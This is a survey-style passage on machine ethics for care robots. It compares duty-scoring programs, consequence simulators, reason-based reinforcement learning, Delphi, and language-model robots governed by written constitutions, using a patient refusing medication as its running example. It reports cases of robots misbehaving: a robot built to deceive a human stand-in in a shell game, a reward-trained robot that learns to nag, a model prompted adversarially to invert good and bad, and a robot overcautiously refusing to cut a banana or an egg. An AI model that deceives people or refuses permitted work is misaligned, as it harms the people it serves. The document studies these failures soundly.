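| Makes debilitating symptoms disappear | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 | Notify |
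| Prevents harm | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | +2, 0, −2 | Notify |

According to the principle the program learned from these cases, an action is preferable to its alternative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It leads by at least 1 on avoiding harm.
- It leads by at least 3 on doing good.
- It trails by no more than 1 on avoiding harm, 3 on doing good and 1 on autonomy.

The case of a patient refusing a vitamin is similar to that of the medicine for comfort. Notifying the nurse scores no better than accepting the refusal on harm, and its advantage of 2 on doing good is too small. It also scores 2 lower on autonomy, so it fails the last condition. Accepting the refusal meets that condition because it scores the same on harm, only 2 lower on doing good, and higher on autonomy. The robot therefore accepts the refusal.

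If the person entering the scores thinks the vitamin does considerable good rather than a little, both benefit scores move by one point, the lead grows to 4 and the robot pages the nurse. Scoring the missed vitamin as harmful has the same effect. The verdict therefore depends on whether somebody judges a benefit "small" or "considerable", and the program cannot check that judgement.

Changing the autonomy scores cannot stop the robot from notifying once harm is involved, because a lead on harm is enough by itself to justify notifying. MedEthEx would let a clear-headed patient refuse an antibiotic and die. The later program has a narrower scale for autonomy, so a robot using it would treat a clear-headed refusal of a heart drug like a confused one. Anderson and Anderson think this dilemma doesn't need the wider scale, which is defensible because paging a nurse forces nothing on the patient.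 But the robot would still page a nurse after every refusal, even if the patient had thought carefully before rejecting the drug.

The principle also has a gap that does not show up in the Andersons' own cases, where the scores for the two actions always mirror each other, so that +1 for one means −1 for the other. Suppose that notifying the nurse would prevent some harm and scores +1, while accepting the refusal scores 0 because the patient may still take the pill later. Doing good is not involved, and the autonomy scores are unchanged. Notifying is then preferable because it leads by 1 on harm, but accepting is also preferable because it trails by only 1 on harm and leads on autonomy. The principle ranks each action above the other, so the robot cannot reach a verdict. The Andersons call verdicts on untested cases provisional, and they plan to extend the method to actions whose scores do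 not mirror each other.

In another case, the medicine again offers only a small benefit, but the patient does not respond to the reminder. The right answer is now to notify the nurse, even though the scores are the same as for the patient who said no, where the right answer was not to notify. To resolve this contradiction, the ethicist adds a duty to maintain interaction with the patient to the list. The robot then respects a spoken refusal of a vitamin but notifies the nurse when the patient does not respond.

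On a real ward the stakes also change with time. A doctor gives a program called EthEl the time a dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and, once she has disregarded a reminder, for notifying the overseeing nurse. It acts when the principle ranks acting above waiting. EthEl would notify the nurse quickly if missing a drug could cause serious harm within two hours, but might never do so over a refused vitamin.

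*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the approach in a simulated and a real robot. In one version the robot has six possible actions, such as charging its battery, reminding a patient or notifying the overseer, and it scores each on seven duties. When a reminder is due, reminding is the only action that scores positively on honouring commitments. The principle ranks it first, even though it scores −1 on keeping the robot ready for use.

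The method depends on ethicists agreeing, so the Andersons would keep machines out of disputed decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2014) add in *GenEth* that the program can at least show what a disagreement is about, such as whether ethicists see different considerations or weigh the same ones differently. In an "Ethical Turing Test" of 140 questions, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123, or about 88 percent. That is a good result, but the 17 disputed answers matter because the method relies on consensus. The training answers for MedEthEx also came only from a book by two bioethicists and the intuitions of the project's ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus.

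A principle learned for one dilemma is of little use in another. Anderson and Anderson also trained their program to decide when a car should take control from its driver. The duties in that case include staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. The car should take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. None of this follows from the principle about refused medicine, so ethicists have to supply new cases for each kind of decision they want a robot to make.

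### Simulating the consequences

Winfield's robots contain what he calls a consequence engine, a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. Sharkey describes experiments from 2014 in which a robot had to reach a goal in an area with a dangerous "hole". Other robots, standing in for people, moved through the same area and could fall in. Before it moved, the robot simulated its possible actions to predict where it and the others would end up. It then chose between the predicted outcomes using preferences that the programmers had set. It could, for example, leave its route to block the path of a stand-in that was heading for the hole.

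Winfield and his colleagues thought this behaviour closely matched Asimov's first law, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Then they sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. The programmers had given the robot no way to decide which to rescue first, and it sometimes dithered between the two routes. Sharkey points out that this hesitation, which may have looked like an agonised choice, was a consequence of the programming.

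A rule for breaking ties would have ended the dithering. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests that when competing duties are nearly equal, a machine can choose either one when its time is up. He quotes what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once told Susan Anderson, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This is reasonable when two people are in equal danger, because any rescue is better than none. It is a worse way to choose between a patient's safety and her right to refuse, where a near-tie is a good reason to call a person.

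Winfield defends the focus on consequences partly on practical grounds. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he writes that a robot can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows an ethics of duty or virtue. He also reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's argument that any plausible moral theory has to give consequences some weight. Winfield can therefore claim that his robot takes one kind of moral consideration into account, without making the much stronger claim that it can choose the right action all things considered.

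That stronger claim is the one that matters at a bedside. If a patient refuses a pill, a consequence engine in a care robot would have to simulate accepting her refusal, repeating the reminder and paging the nurse. For each option, it would need to predict how missing the drug would affect her, whether she would give in and whether the nurse would come. This is far harder than predicting the path of a small robot across a floor. If the simulator predicts that one more reminder will get her to swallow the pill without complaint, the engine will favour the reminder. It will give weight to her refusal only if the programmers have decided to count overriding it as a harm in itself.

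Winfield and Sharkey disagree about how to classify the robot. Winfield says it reasons about ethics because it predicts the effects of its actions and applies rules to them, so he counts it as one of Moor's explicit ethical agents. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie", since its harm-minimising rules are hard-coded and it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Sharkey doubts that it is more than an implicit agent, because it handles a single situation and offers no justifications. The missing justification matters more than the label. The Andersons' program can identify the condition that produced a verdict and trace it back to the cases it came from, so a nurse who disagrees knows what to dispute. Winfield's robot could at best show her a list of predicted outcomes.

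A consequence engine can also be used against people. Sharkey recounts how Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a robot watch a stand-in for a human play a shell game. The stand-in had to approach the correct one of two shells. The helpful version of the robot signalled when the stand-in was heading for the wrong shell. A competitive version got to the correct shell first and kept the stand-in away from it. An "aggressive" version deceived the stand-in and sent it the wrong way.

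A small change can make a helpful robot harmful, because helping someone and thwarting them take the same skills. A robot that can work out where a person is going and what would redirect them already has most of what it needs to mislead them. The programmer only has to change which outcomes it prefers. A care robot that can predict which reminder will persuade a patient to take her heart drug can also predict which remark will persuade her to buy an expensive supplement.

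Engineers could lock the robot's preferences, record every change to them and test its behaviour after each update. These safeguards would probably stop a thief or a meddling relative, but they would do much less to stop a manufacturer or a hospital, which have legitimate access to the settings and may have their own reasons to change them. The Andersons' duties can be abused in the same way, because anyone who can edit the scores can reverse the verdicts. But a pill dispenser that contains no model of the patient cannot deceive her, however it is reprogrammed. This gives some support to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who want robots to be merely safe.

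### Adding moral reasons to a robot that learns from rewards

Many robots now learn by reinforcement learning. Engineers give the program a numerical reward for results they want, and it learns by trial and error which behaviour earns more reward. A care robot rewarded for every swallowed pill might well learn to nag, because nagging gets more pills swallowed. Engineers could subtract points for nagging, but Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that this approach tends to make the robot judge actions purely by their outcomes. This ties the robot to one disputed family of moral theories, even if nobody intended that.

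Dargasz keeps the learning in place and adds an ethics module. Its reasoning unit receives morally relevant facts and applies default rules, which derive obligations from those facts but can be overridden by other rules. When the robot cannot meet two obligations at once, a priority order among the rules determines which one applies. The unit outputs a set of obligations that the robot must meet while it carries out its task.

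Her test world is a simulated river with a narrow bridge, where the agent has to carry a package from the northern shore to the southern one. People wander about, and those who fall into the water drown unless the agent rescues them in time. If someone is on the bridge, one rule obliges the agent not to push them off, and if someone is in the water, another obliges it to rescue them.

The design enforces these obligations in different ways. Not pushing people is a limit on everything the agent does, so one suitable method is shielding, which blocks forbidden actions before the agent can take them. Rescuing someone is a task in itself, which the agent has to learn through separate training.

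The agent learns its rules from feedback. At first it may deliver its package and ignore a drowning person. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the reasoning unit adds the rule. The agent learns priorities in the same way. A care robot could start with no rule about refusals and press a patient who has already said no. A nurse would tell it that the refusal was a reason to stop. If a patient refused insulin, she might add that preventing serious harm takes priority and that the robot should have called her.

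This approach has a practical advantage over subtracting points. A rule such as "if she refuses, stop asking" applies whenever a patient refuses, and staff can read it. A three-point penalty for nagging is much harder to interpret, and whether it stops the robot from nagging depends on how many points the robot earns when a patient swallows a pill.

The evidence for the design is still limited. Dargasz built a prototype and reports that in initial tests it learned moral rules from feedback and acted on them. She also reports promising results from comparing it with a popular alternative that trains an agent on moral and practical rewards together. All the tests took place in simulated worlds, and the moral judge was a rule-based program. Real nurses would give feedback late, disagree with one another and sometimes change their minds. Dargasz acknowledges limitations in both the design and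 the prototype. Among other objections, she considers the charge that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their probability.

Her own example shows why that objection is serious. An agent that ranks rescuing people above not pushing them may knock someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning. Dargasz regards this as arguably sound moral reasoning. But in her test world anyone who falls into the water will drown without help, so the agent has endangered a second person to save the first. Whether this is right surely depends on how likely the agent is to save both, and a simple ranking of two rules doesn't include that likelihood. On a ward, a robot that put preventing harm before respecting refusals would likewise treat a slight risk of a headache like a high risk of a heart attack, unless someone wrote separate rules for them. The Andersons' graded scores handle this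 difference better.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to do without a list of moral rules. His logic formalises Immanuel Kant's test that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. It takes an action and its purpose, such as "I will hide the pill in the patient's pudding so that she takes it", constructs a world in which everyone with that purpose acts the same way, and checks whether the action would still achieve the purpose. If every carer hid pills in food, patients would presumably stop eating it, so the trick would fail and the verdict would be that hiding the pill is wrong. The logic contains no rule against deception, but someone has to supply the fact that patients would become suspicious. Olson demonstrates it with formal proofs on three cases from Kantian ethics, not with a robot. For now he also leaves circumstances out of the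 principles, because people could tailor the circumstances to get the answer they want, so the test cannot consider whether the patient has dementia unless this is part of the action or its purpose.

### What people still have to supply

Each of these robots can calculate correctly and still be wrong about the patient. If the microphone doesn't pick up the patient saying that she took the pill at seven, the Andersons' program will score a refusal that never happened, Winfield's robot will simulate the effects of a missed dose, and Dargasz's will apply the rule about refusals. The hole and the river are easy cases because a sensor or a simulation can detect that somebody is in danger. It is much harder to detect whether a patient understands what she is refusing, and when a robot is alone with her at night, there is no health worker to judge whether she does.

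People also have to decide what counts morally. The Andersons' program took no account of a patient's silence until somebody entered a case about it. In Winfield's experiments the only harm was falling into the hole, and Dargasz's agent leaves people to drown until the moral judge corrects it. Learning from mistakes is harmless in a simulation, but on a ward a patient could be harmed before the robot learns. A hospital could reduce the risk by collecting cases from nurses before the robot starts work, though it would still miss some. For instance, the duties the Andersons' program learned for the refused dose do not include privacy, even though a patient may care a great deal about who hears that she refused.

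Finally, somebody needs the authority to set the weights. The Andersons give it to ethicists who agree with one another, in Winfield's design the programmers have it, and Dargasz proposes a moral judge whom the people affected by the system could appoint or form themselves. When a patient refuses a dose, it makes sense to divide the job. A doctor knows best how dangerous it is to miss a heart drug, so the doctor should score the harm. When the benefit is comfort or relief from symptoms, the patient should score it, because she knows best what that is worth to her. EthEl takes both scores from the overseer. If the patient set the benefit score, refusing a medicine she considers worthless would no longer bring a nurse to her bed, unless missing it would harm her.

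## Scripted lines, learned answers and live reasoning compared

A robot can tell a patient that she should take her heart medication without having a moral reasoner. Someone can write the sentence in advance, or a program can produce it after learning from people's judgements.

### Scripts and hidden operators

A scripted robot uses a detector to match what its microphone and camera pick up to a situation on a list, such as "patient refuses dose". A rule then selects what the robot says in that situation. If the patient refuses a heart drug, the robot might say, "I think you should take this one, so I'm going to tell the nurse." If it's a vitamin, the robot might say, "All right."

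A good line can still come at the wrong moment. If a patient on the phone with her sister says "not now", a crude detector may register a refused dose, and the robot will lecture her about her heart during the call. The designers can add a category for postponed doses, but another patient may say "my daughter told me to stop taking those", which fits neither category and which a nurse would want to know.

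Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, think it is impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance. They want algorithms that let a robot learn and update the norms of the place where it works. Their argument is weaker for a robot with one job. If that job is giving patients pills, for example, staff could script answers to the twenty things patients most often say about a pill and have the robot call a nurse for everything else. Robots with one job are still the most common kind. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots do narrow, repetitive tasks that people have programmed beforehand or control from a distance.

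Researchers also run Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe acts by itself. At a bedside, the operator would watch through a camera, notice the refusal and press a button for one of several prepared lines, or type a new one. This avoids the detector's mistakes and lets researchers study a robot that nobody can build yet.

Such a study can show how a robot's wording affects listeners. Suppose the hidden operator has the robot say "You should take it" to sixty patients and "It would be wrong to skip it" to sixty others, assigned at random. If the second group finds the robot much bossier, the wording is very likely the reason. But the study cannot show that a robot would know when to say either sentence, since a person decided that. If patients conclude that the robot understands right and wrong, this shows how they perceive its moral agency,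 and the operator's good timing probably contributed to that impression. A robot without an operator would sometimes mishear a patient and scold her by mistake, so people might rate it lower.

An experiment without a hidden operator can have the same limit. If researchers show a video of a robot speaking a prepared line, or arrange the scene so that only one situation can occur, the robot has nothing to work out. Readers of experiments on robots' moral speech should therefore check who recognised the situation and who chose the words. If people did both, the results are only about the sentence and its delivery.

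### Learning from other people's judgements

Delphi learns its answers from a large collection of people's opinions instead of taking them from a scriptwriter. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe it as a system that predicts how people would judge an everyday situation. A user who types "helping a friend" gets "it's good", and one who types "helping a friend spread fake news" gets "it's bad". For each situation, Delphi produces a class (good, bad or discretionary, meaning the choice is up to the person) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

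The Delphi team took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank. This set holds 1.7 million examples from four existing collections of judgements by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The first Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), explains that the Norm Bank uses these judgements unchanged. The team also added reworded versions. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement that doing so is rude, and taught Delphi to disagree with it. The Norm Bank therefore contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements, and most of them come from educated white Americans.

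On examples it had not seen, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8 percent of the time. GPT-4, now an old model, agreed 79.5 percent of the time without this training. Delphi's verdicts also changed with the details of a case. It called killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". Still, a care robot that made ten moral remarks a day with this accuracy would contradict crowdworkers about five times a week. It would probably do worse on a ward, because the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples.

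The accuracy also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that an earlier Delphi scored 94.5 percent when "good" and "discretionary" counted as one class, but 80.4 percent when they counted separately. Jiang and colleagues combine the two classes in part of their testing because the boundary between them is often unclear. The boundary is important when a patient refuses a dose, because a robot should be able to tell her that skipping a vitamin is up to her without calling it good.

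Delphi made some troubling errors about human rights and local customs. Its makers combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the resulting statements, and with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent, which suggests that some errors reflected how the world is rather than how it should be. Delphi also judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, although people there consider it unclean.

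The public found more failures when an early version of Delphi went online. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts too. Its makers gave the example of running a red light, which they said being in a hurry should never excuse.

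Talat and colleagues responded to the first paper with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They doubt that anyone could define a representative sample of moral situations, and they object that the training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad", which is medical advice. A robot at a patient's bedside could easily confuse the two in the same way. The patient may agree that skipping a heart drug is bad for her but deny that it is morally wrong. A robot that uses "bad" for both will miss her point.

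Olson cites a deeper objection from Talat and colleagues, that a machine trained only on examples infers what ought to be from what is. If nine in ten crowdworkers think it wrong to refuse an antibiotic, that shows what crowdworkers believe, not that a patient whose religion forbids the drug is wrong to refuse it. Averaging many opinions makes this worse for the patient, because his own view hardly affects the average.

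Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's moral judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns, and the team agrees that machines need that correction too. They also argue that researchers who write rules for a machine put in more of their own values than researchers who collect other people's examples. They say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions.

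This reply holds as long as researchers only use Delphi to predict opinion. It fails when a robot tells a patient "it's wrong", because she will take that as a judgement on her conduct. The robot could instead say "most people would think you should take the pill", but majority opinion is a poor reason to take it.

The Andersons' method is open to a similar objection, since agreement among ethicists is also a fact about what some people think. But a nurse can read their program's principle and reject it, which isn't possible with Delphi because nobody can find a principle by reading the 11 billion numbers inside it.

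### Whom would a language-model robot help first?

General-purpose language models now run robots too. In the system Parada describes, a reasoning model handles conversation and plans the steps of a task, and a second model turns those steps into movements. Nobody has to write the robot's lines. Its moral views come from its training and from the prompt, the text an operator or user gives it.

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whom robots governed by large language models would help first. They worry about a "tyranny of the mean", in which training on average opinion flattens the differences between people's values. Their nine scenarios came from care, education and public services. In one, a therapy robot must choose between helping three distressed residents with dementia and helping one. In another, a rehabilitation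 robot can treat either a CEO or a homeless patient. They put each scenario to four models in four languages, with four kinds of prompt and 100 repetitions, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

They compared the answers with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico all tended to favour larger groups, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest, the preference for sparing more people is 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan. A model that followed these differences would choose the larger group more often in English than in Japanese.

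To measure this, Ng and Kasneci checked whether the model put each pair of countries in the same order as the human data. Their score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs, including ties. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that ignores culture scores about 0. The overall score was 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored close to 0. In 52 percent of the test settings, the model picked the same option all 100 times.

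A robot with a low score is not necessarily unfair. A robot that copied a national preference for high-status people would treat the CEO first. Ng and Kasneci accept this and present the human data as a description of opinion, which rights and anti-discrimination law may override.

In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o often favoured the lower-status person in care and the higher-status person in services. A hospital that picks a model for its price or speed may therefore also be picking a policy on who gets help first, without anyone having discussed it.

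Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling the models which country they were in made no overall difference, and asking them to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Giving them examples of how people in the country tend to choose raised it to 0.319. Those examples nearly give the model the answer, but Ng and Kasneci point out that the gains were too uneven for this to explain them fully. With the examples, the models followed the human differences more often on age and status but less often on group size.

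The audit is limited because it used text prompts without a physical robot, and all four models are now old. It also always made the larger group, the younger person and the higher-status person option A, and some language models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by lowering every result by the same amount, which could hardly have changed the order of the countries. They also note that about a fifth of the completely fixed results were for option B, so a preference for the first option cannot explain every result.

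### Written rules for robots

A hospital that does not want the model to decide such things could give it written rules. Google DeepMind uses the term "robot constitution" for a list of rules in ordinary language that goes at the start of the model's prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because the laws are in English. Language models remove that obstacle because they can take instructions in English.

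People can write a constitution by hand, but Sermanet and colleagues mostly generated theirs. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggested something that would make each scene riskier, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote instructions that would be harmless or harmful in the new scene, along with rules against the harmful ones. Another step was to find cases where a rule gives the wrong result and amend the rule. Asimov's first law, for instance, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

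With the best constitution, the model's answers matched people's 84.3 percent of the time on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. That figure averages two tests. In the normal test, the model scored 87.7 percent with the constitution and 83.6 percent without one. In the adversarial test, the model was instructed to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying any constitution, and it scored 80.9 percent with the constitution and 33.6 percent without one. The constitution therefore added about four points in the normal test and about 47 in the adversarial test, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.

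The best constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, which makes it slow to use and hard for hospital staff to check. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored 82.3 percent, so most of the extra length added very little to the score.

Rules written in ordinary language still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the egg's status a moral question on which people disagree.

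A refused dose would be a harder case. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans" and also to obtain consent before any action. When a clear-headed patient refuses a heart drug, "always" suggests that her safety comes first, but her well-being may include having people respect her decisions. The language model has to resolve this, so it still makes the moral judgement that the rules were supposed to settle in advance.

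Google DeepMind's later work has mostly added tests rather than rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which covers injuries, the limits of a robot's body and dangers that develop in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, models did better on text than on video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular body, and small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in the cloud. A robot that must work offline may therefore have weaker judgement.

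In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A care robot needs to ask for help when it cannot tell whether a person is refusing or confused. But *ARC* points out that passing such a test does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the company's newest reasoning model, tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example.

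### Comparing the three approaches

| | Scripted lines | Learned answers (Delphi, language models) | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | The robot uses a default or speaks the wrong line | The robot nearly always has an answer, which may be sensible or absurd | The robot can weigh familiar considerations in new combinations but overlooks new considerations |
| Predictability | The same detected situation brings the same line | The answer may change with the wording, the language or the model | The same inputs normally bring the same verdict |
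| Checking before release | Staff can read every line but must test the detector | Staff can only test a sample of conversations | Staff can read the rules or principle but must test the inputs |
| Who answers for an error | Whoever wrote and approved the line | The model's developer, the robot's maker and the hospital may each blame another | Whoever supplied the cases, scores or priorities |
| Repeated conversations | The robot is consistent but soon repeats itself | The robot varies its words but may contradict itself | The verdicts are consistent, but something else must supply the words |

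Learned answers have a real advantage over scripted lines only in unforeseen cases, and how much that matters depends on what the robot could do instead. On a ward, a scripted robot that doesn't understand a patient can fetch a nurse, which is usually better than improvising an answer. A companion robot that talks with a lonely person all day would have to fetch someone every few minutes, so scripts are hardly an option. But giving a robot more freedom to talk also makes it harder for its makers to predict what it will say.

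Testing reduces this uncertainty slowly. Suppose a hospital tests 300 conversations about refused doses and finds no bad answers. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean one every other day if there were fifty such conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that nobody updates the model afterwards. With a script, staff can read all forty lines in an afternoon, though testing the detector would be just as slow.

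Responsibility is easiest to assign when a robot follows a script, because somebody approved the exact words. If the robot uses a language model, a hospital might say it could not have foreseen what the robot said. That would be a weak excuse if the developer had told the hospital not to use the model in healthcare. Even if the hospital named a responsible person in advance, that person would be answering for sentences nobody had read before the robot said them.

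Experiments with a single conversation cannot show how well a robot's speech works over weeks. A patient who hears the same reproach about her heart drug every evening will probably have stopped listening by the thirtieth. Staff could write ten versions, but all of them would need to be equally strong. "I'd take it if I were you" is friendlier than "you should take it", but it is also weaker. A language model can easily vary the wording, but the robot might then tell her on Monday that the dose is her choice and on Tuesday that skipping it is irresponsible. She may then learn to keep asking until she gets the answer she wants. A record of earlier verdicts would prevent much of this if the model reliably used it.

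### Separating the verdict from the wording

Engineers can combine these approaches. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi that splits a situation into parts. It splits "mass genocide for greater good", which the original Delphi had judged neutral, into the genocide and the greater good. The program collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole, the parts and several paraphrases, adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for contradictions among them. It then chooses the overall verdict that fits best with the others, which in this case is negative. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on difficult cases from the public website and 2 percent less accurate on ordinary ones. This trade-off seems acceptable on a ward, because staff can also trace which rule or prediction led to a verdict.

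*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) gives the rules more power. It uses a logic of obligations with exceptions to block illegal movements before the robot makes them. The rules apply to facts supplied by a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will change after an action, so they depend on accurate predictions. If the world model fails to predict that a patient will try to stand up, a rule about keeping clear of people will not protect her.

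A hospital could have its robot reach verdicts by explicit reasoning and use a language model only to word them. If a patient refused a vitamin, the verdict would be to accept the refusal without telling the nurse. The language model would turn that verdict into a sentence, and another program would check the sentence before the robot spoke it. If the check failed, the robot would use a scripted line. The patient would hear natural speech, and staff could inspect the principle behind the verdict.

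The language model may still change the strength of the verdict when putting it into words, so that "she may skip it" becomes "good idea, skip it". A simple check could miss this. To test Delphi's phrases, Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 of them into positive and negative. If a robot's checker worked the same way and the verdict was that the refusal is allowed, it would block "that's wrong" but accept "that's good", because "allowed" and "good" both count as positive.

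A language model may also add a reason of its own. If the reasoner found a slight risk and the robot says "your heart could stop tonight", it will frighten the patient with something that played no part in the verdict. Leaving out part of the verdict can be just as bad. If the verdict is to accept the refusal and notify the nurse, and the robot says only "That's fine, it's your decision", every word is defensible, but the patient will wrongly believe that the matter is private.

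Ordinary safety filters are unlikely to catch unfair pressure on a patient. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes dialogue policies against harmful content such as hate speech, sexually explicit material and the disclosure of personal information. A robot that says "Your daughter will be so disappointed" to a patient who has already decided is applying unfair pressure, but the remark contains none of these.

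Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check both the robot's actions and its replies to people. They have not built the whole system, but they tested such a check on seven dangerous driving situations, including collisions with a bus and a pedestrian. With some constitutions, it caught every dangerous command. Telling "should" from "may" in a polite sentence is a subtler task, and a checker that is also a language model may make the same mistake as the model it checks.

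Follow-up questions are harder still. After the robot accepts the patient's refusal of a vitamin, she may ask, "So I can skip the white one too?" The white one is her heart drug, which the reasoner has not considered. A language model can easily answer "of course", because that fits the friendly conversation. To prevent this, the program would again need a detector to recognise that the question requires a new verdict and must go back to the reasoner. If the detector is unsure which pill she means, the robot should ask her or call the nurse.

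## What makes a robot's moral judgement believable

A robot's moral judgement is believable when listeners accept it as fitting and sincere coming from that robot. Even an accurately worded judgement can fail to convince. Suppose a patient refuses her heart drug and the robot says, "It would be wrong to skip this one." She may find "wrong" far too strong a word for one missed pill. She may accept that judgement from a nurse but not from a machine. She may ask why and get no answer. Or she may think the robot is joking because it uses the same cheerful voice for the weather forecast.

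Designers therefore have four separate goals: the judgement should fit the situation, fit what people expect of a robot, come with reasons, and be delivered with a voice and body that match its seriousness. Meeting all four can make a judgement believable, but it does not make it correct. For example, a robot could endanger a patient by urging them to take the wrong pill, with a plausible reason and in a grave voice.

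### Verdicts without reasons

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) asked people to question Delphi, the system that learned from crowdworkers' opinions, to find out whether it was morally competent and whether they could trust it. People interacted with Delphi either as a humanlike robot or through a web page.

Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence, morality and trustworthiness. But they faulted Delphi for being unable to justify its judgements, and had little intention of relying on such a system. The team reported the same pattern in the 2026 journal version.

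In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi answers "It's rude" to not going to church after telling someone you would be there, and "It's understandable" to thinking that you can't live up to the standards of your heroes. Both answers are sensible, but a patient who heard "It's understandable" about refusing a drug could not tell whether Delphi had considered which drug it was.

The ratings of Delphi are fairly good evidence that short verdicts can fit the situation, because participants asked their own questions instead of reading a few that the researchers had picked. They are weaker evidence about difficult situations, because one person testing a system may never ask the questions it gets badly wrong. The crowds who visited Delphi's public website soon found such questions. Delphi evidently didn't need a humanlike body to earn high ratings.

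The complaint that Delphi gave no reasons is plausible, but nobody tried a version that gave them, so we don't know what effect they would have. The reluctance to rely on Delphi may have another cause. Participants may have felt that moral decisions were theirs to make, however good the advice. In a better test, the robot would tell half of its patients "You should take this one" and give the other half the same advice with a reason.

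People's behaviour may also differ from what they say about relying on a machine. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, conclude that people defer to such advice, within limits.

### Different norms for robots and humans

A judgement that is fine from a nurse may seem odd from a robot if people hold robots to different norms. Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues looked for such differences in a life-and-death dilemma in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there. A drawing showed the agent as a man, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI.

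Participants learned what the agent had decided, then rated its blame on a slider from none to the most possible. The table gives the average blame for the human and the mechanical robot in two of the three experiments, which had 633 and 423 participants. In the later experiment, the agent could save the four by dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks.

| Agent | Blame for sacrificing one to save four | Blame for letting four die |
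|---|---|---|
| Human, earlier experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot, earlier experiment | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Human, later experiment | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, later experiment | 33.6 | 38.7 |

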